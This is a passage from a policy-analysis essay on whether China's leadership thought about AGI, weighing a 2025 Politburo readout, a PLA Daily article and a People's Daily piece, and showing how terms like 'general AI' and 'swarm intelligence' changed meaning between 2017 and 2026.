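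The leaders' silence on AGI doesn't tell us much about their beliefs either. Toner found that the 2025 readout also omits generative AI, large language models, reasoning models and agents. The Politburo certainly knew that these existed, since Chinese regulators had been writing rules for generative AI for two years. The absence of AGI from the readout therefore can't show that the leaders gave it no thought. Toner called the readout "only one brief glimpse" of the Party's thinking. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, thought it plausible but unconfirmed that the session had discussed dangers from the most advanced systems.

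People close to the leadership were discussing AGI in public at the time. The *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper, gave a full page to the subject on 21 January 2025. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, Rong and Hu (2025) asked whether people could control machines more intelligent than themselves, and warned of a surprise attack by an adversary's AGI. Both taught at the National Defense University, which trains China's senior commanders. They wrote out the Chinese term once and then used the English letters "AGI", so they clearly did not mean general-purpose software. The article's English translator concludes that it would be wrong to assume the top leadership has no strategic thinking about AGI. This conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence, because two professors writing in an opinion section don't speak for the Politburo, and the translator found no visible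 follow-up. But the article does show that people one or two levels below the top leaders can discuss AGI seriously while the leaders themselves say nothing about it.

Gao Wen, who had lectured the Politburo in 2018, wrote *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* in February 2025 to explain Xi's statements on AI to readers of *People's Daily*. He described the present as a transition "from weak AI to strong AI", in a passage that the believer in ChinaTalk's debate quotes. Two months later Xi spoke on AI at length and, according to the readout, did not use the phrase. As with Tan in 2018, an adviser was more willing than the leader to talk about human-level machines.

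### Reading a later meaning back into 2017

The term in the 2026 half-sentence may not mean what it meant in Box 1, even though the characters are the same, because the context had changed a great deal. In 2017 no machine had anything like general ability. By 2023 hundreds of millions of people had heard of one that seemed to have it, and both the Politburo and the newspapers explaining its words were writing with that in mind.

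Swarm intelligence (群体智能), another term in the 2026 sentence, shows how such a change can happen. It was one of the plan's eight research lines, and in 2017 it mainly meant large groups of people working together online. In the 2026 sentence it comes just after agents and embodied AI, so it more likely refers to many AI systems working together. Reading the 2026 meaning into the 2017 plan would wrongly suggest that the State Council was already planning teams of AI agents.

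Sceptics can also mistakenly read a later meaning into the 2017 plan. If "general AI" meant large language models in 2023, it need not have meant that in 2017, when such models did not exist. The *People's Daily* article is therefore poor evidence for either side about the meaning of Box 1.

The leadership's later adoption of the term "general AI" shows when it became acceptable at the top, and the timing suggests that ChatGPT was the cause. The leaders had known the plan since 2017 and drew on it in 2018 without taking up general AI, but they adopted the term within five months of ChatGPT's release. If the 2017 phrase had expressed something they already wanted, they would probably have said so sooner. They may have kept quiet for strategic reasons, but silence would have concealed little because the State Council had already published the term.

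None of the four texts identifies the Box 1 topic as the origin of China's policy on general AI. A later official document that did so would be better evidence of continuity, but it would still call for some caution, because Chinese officials like to present new policies as continuations of old ones, and in 2026 they would have good reason to say that the Party had foreseen general AI.
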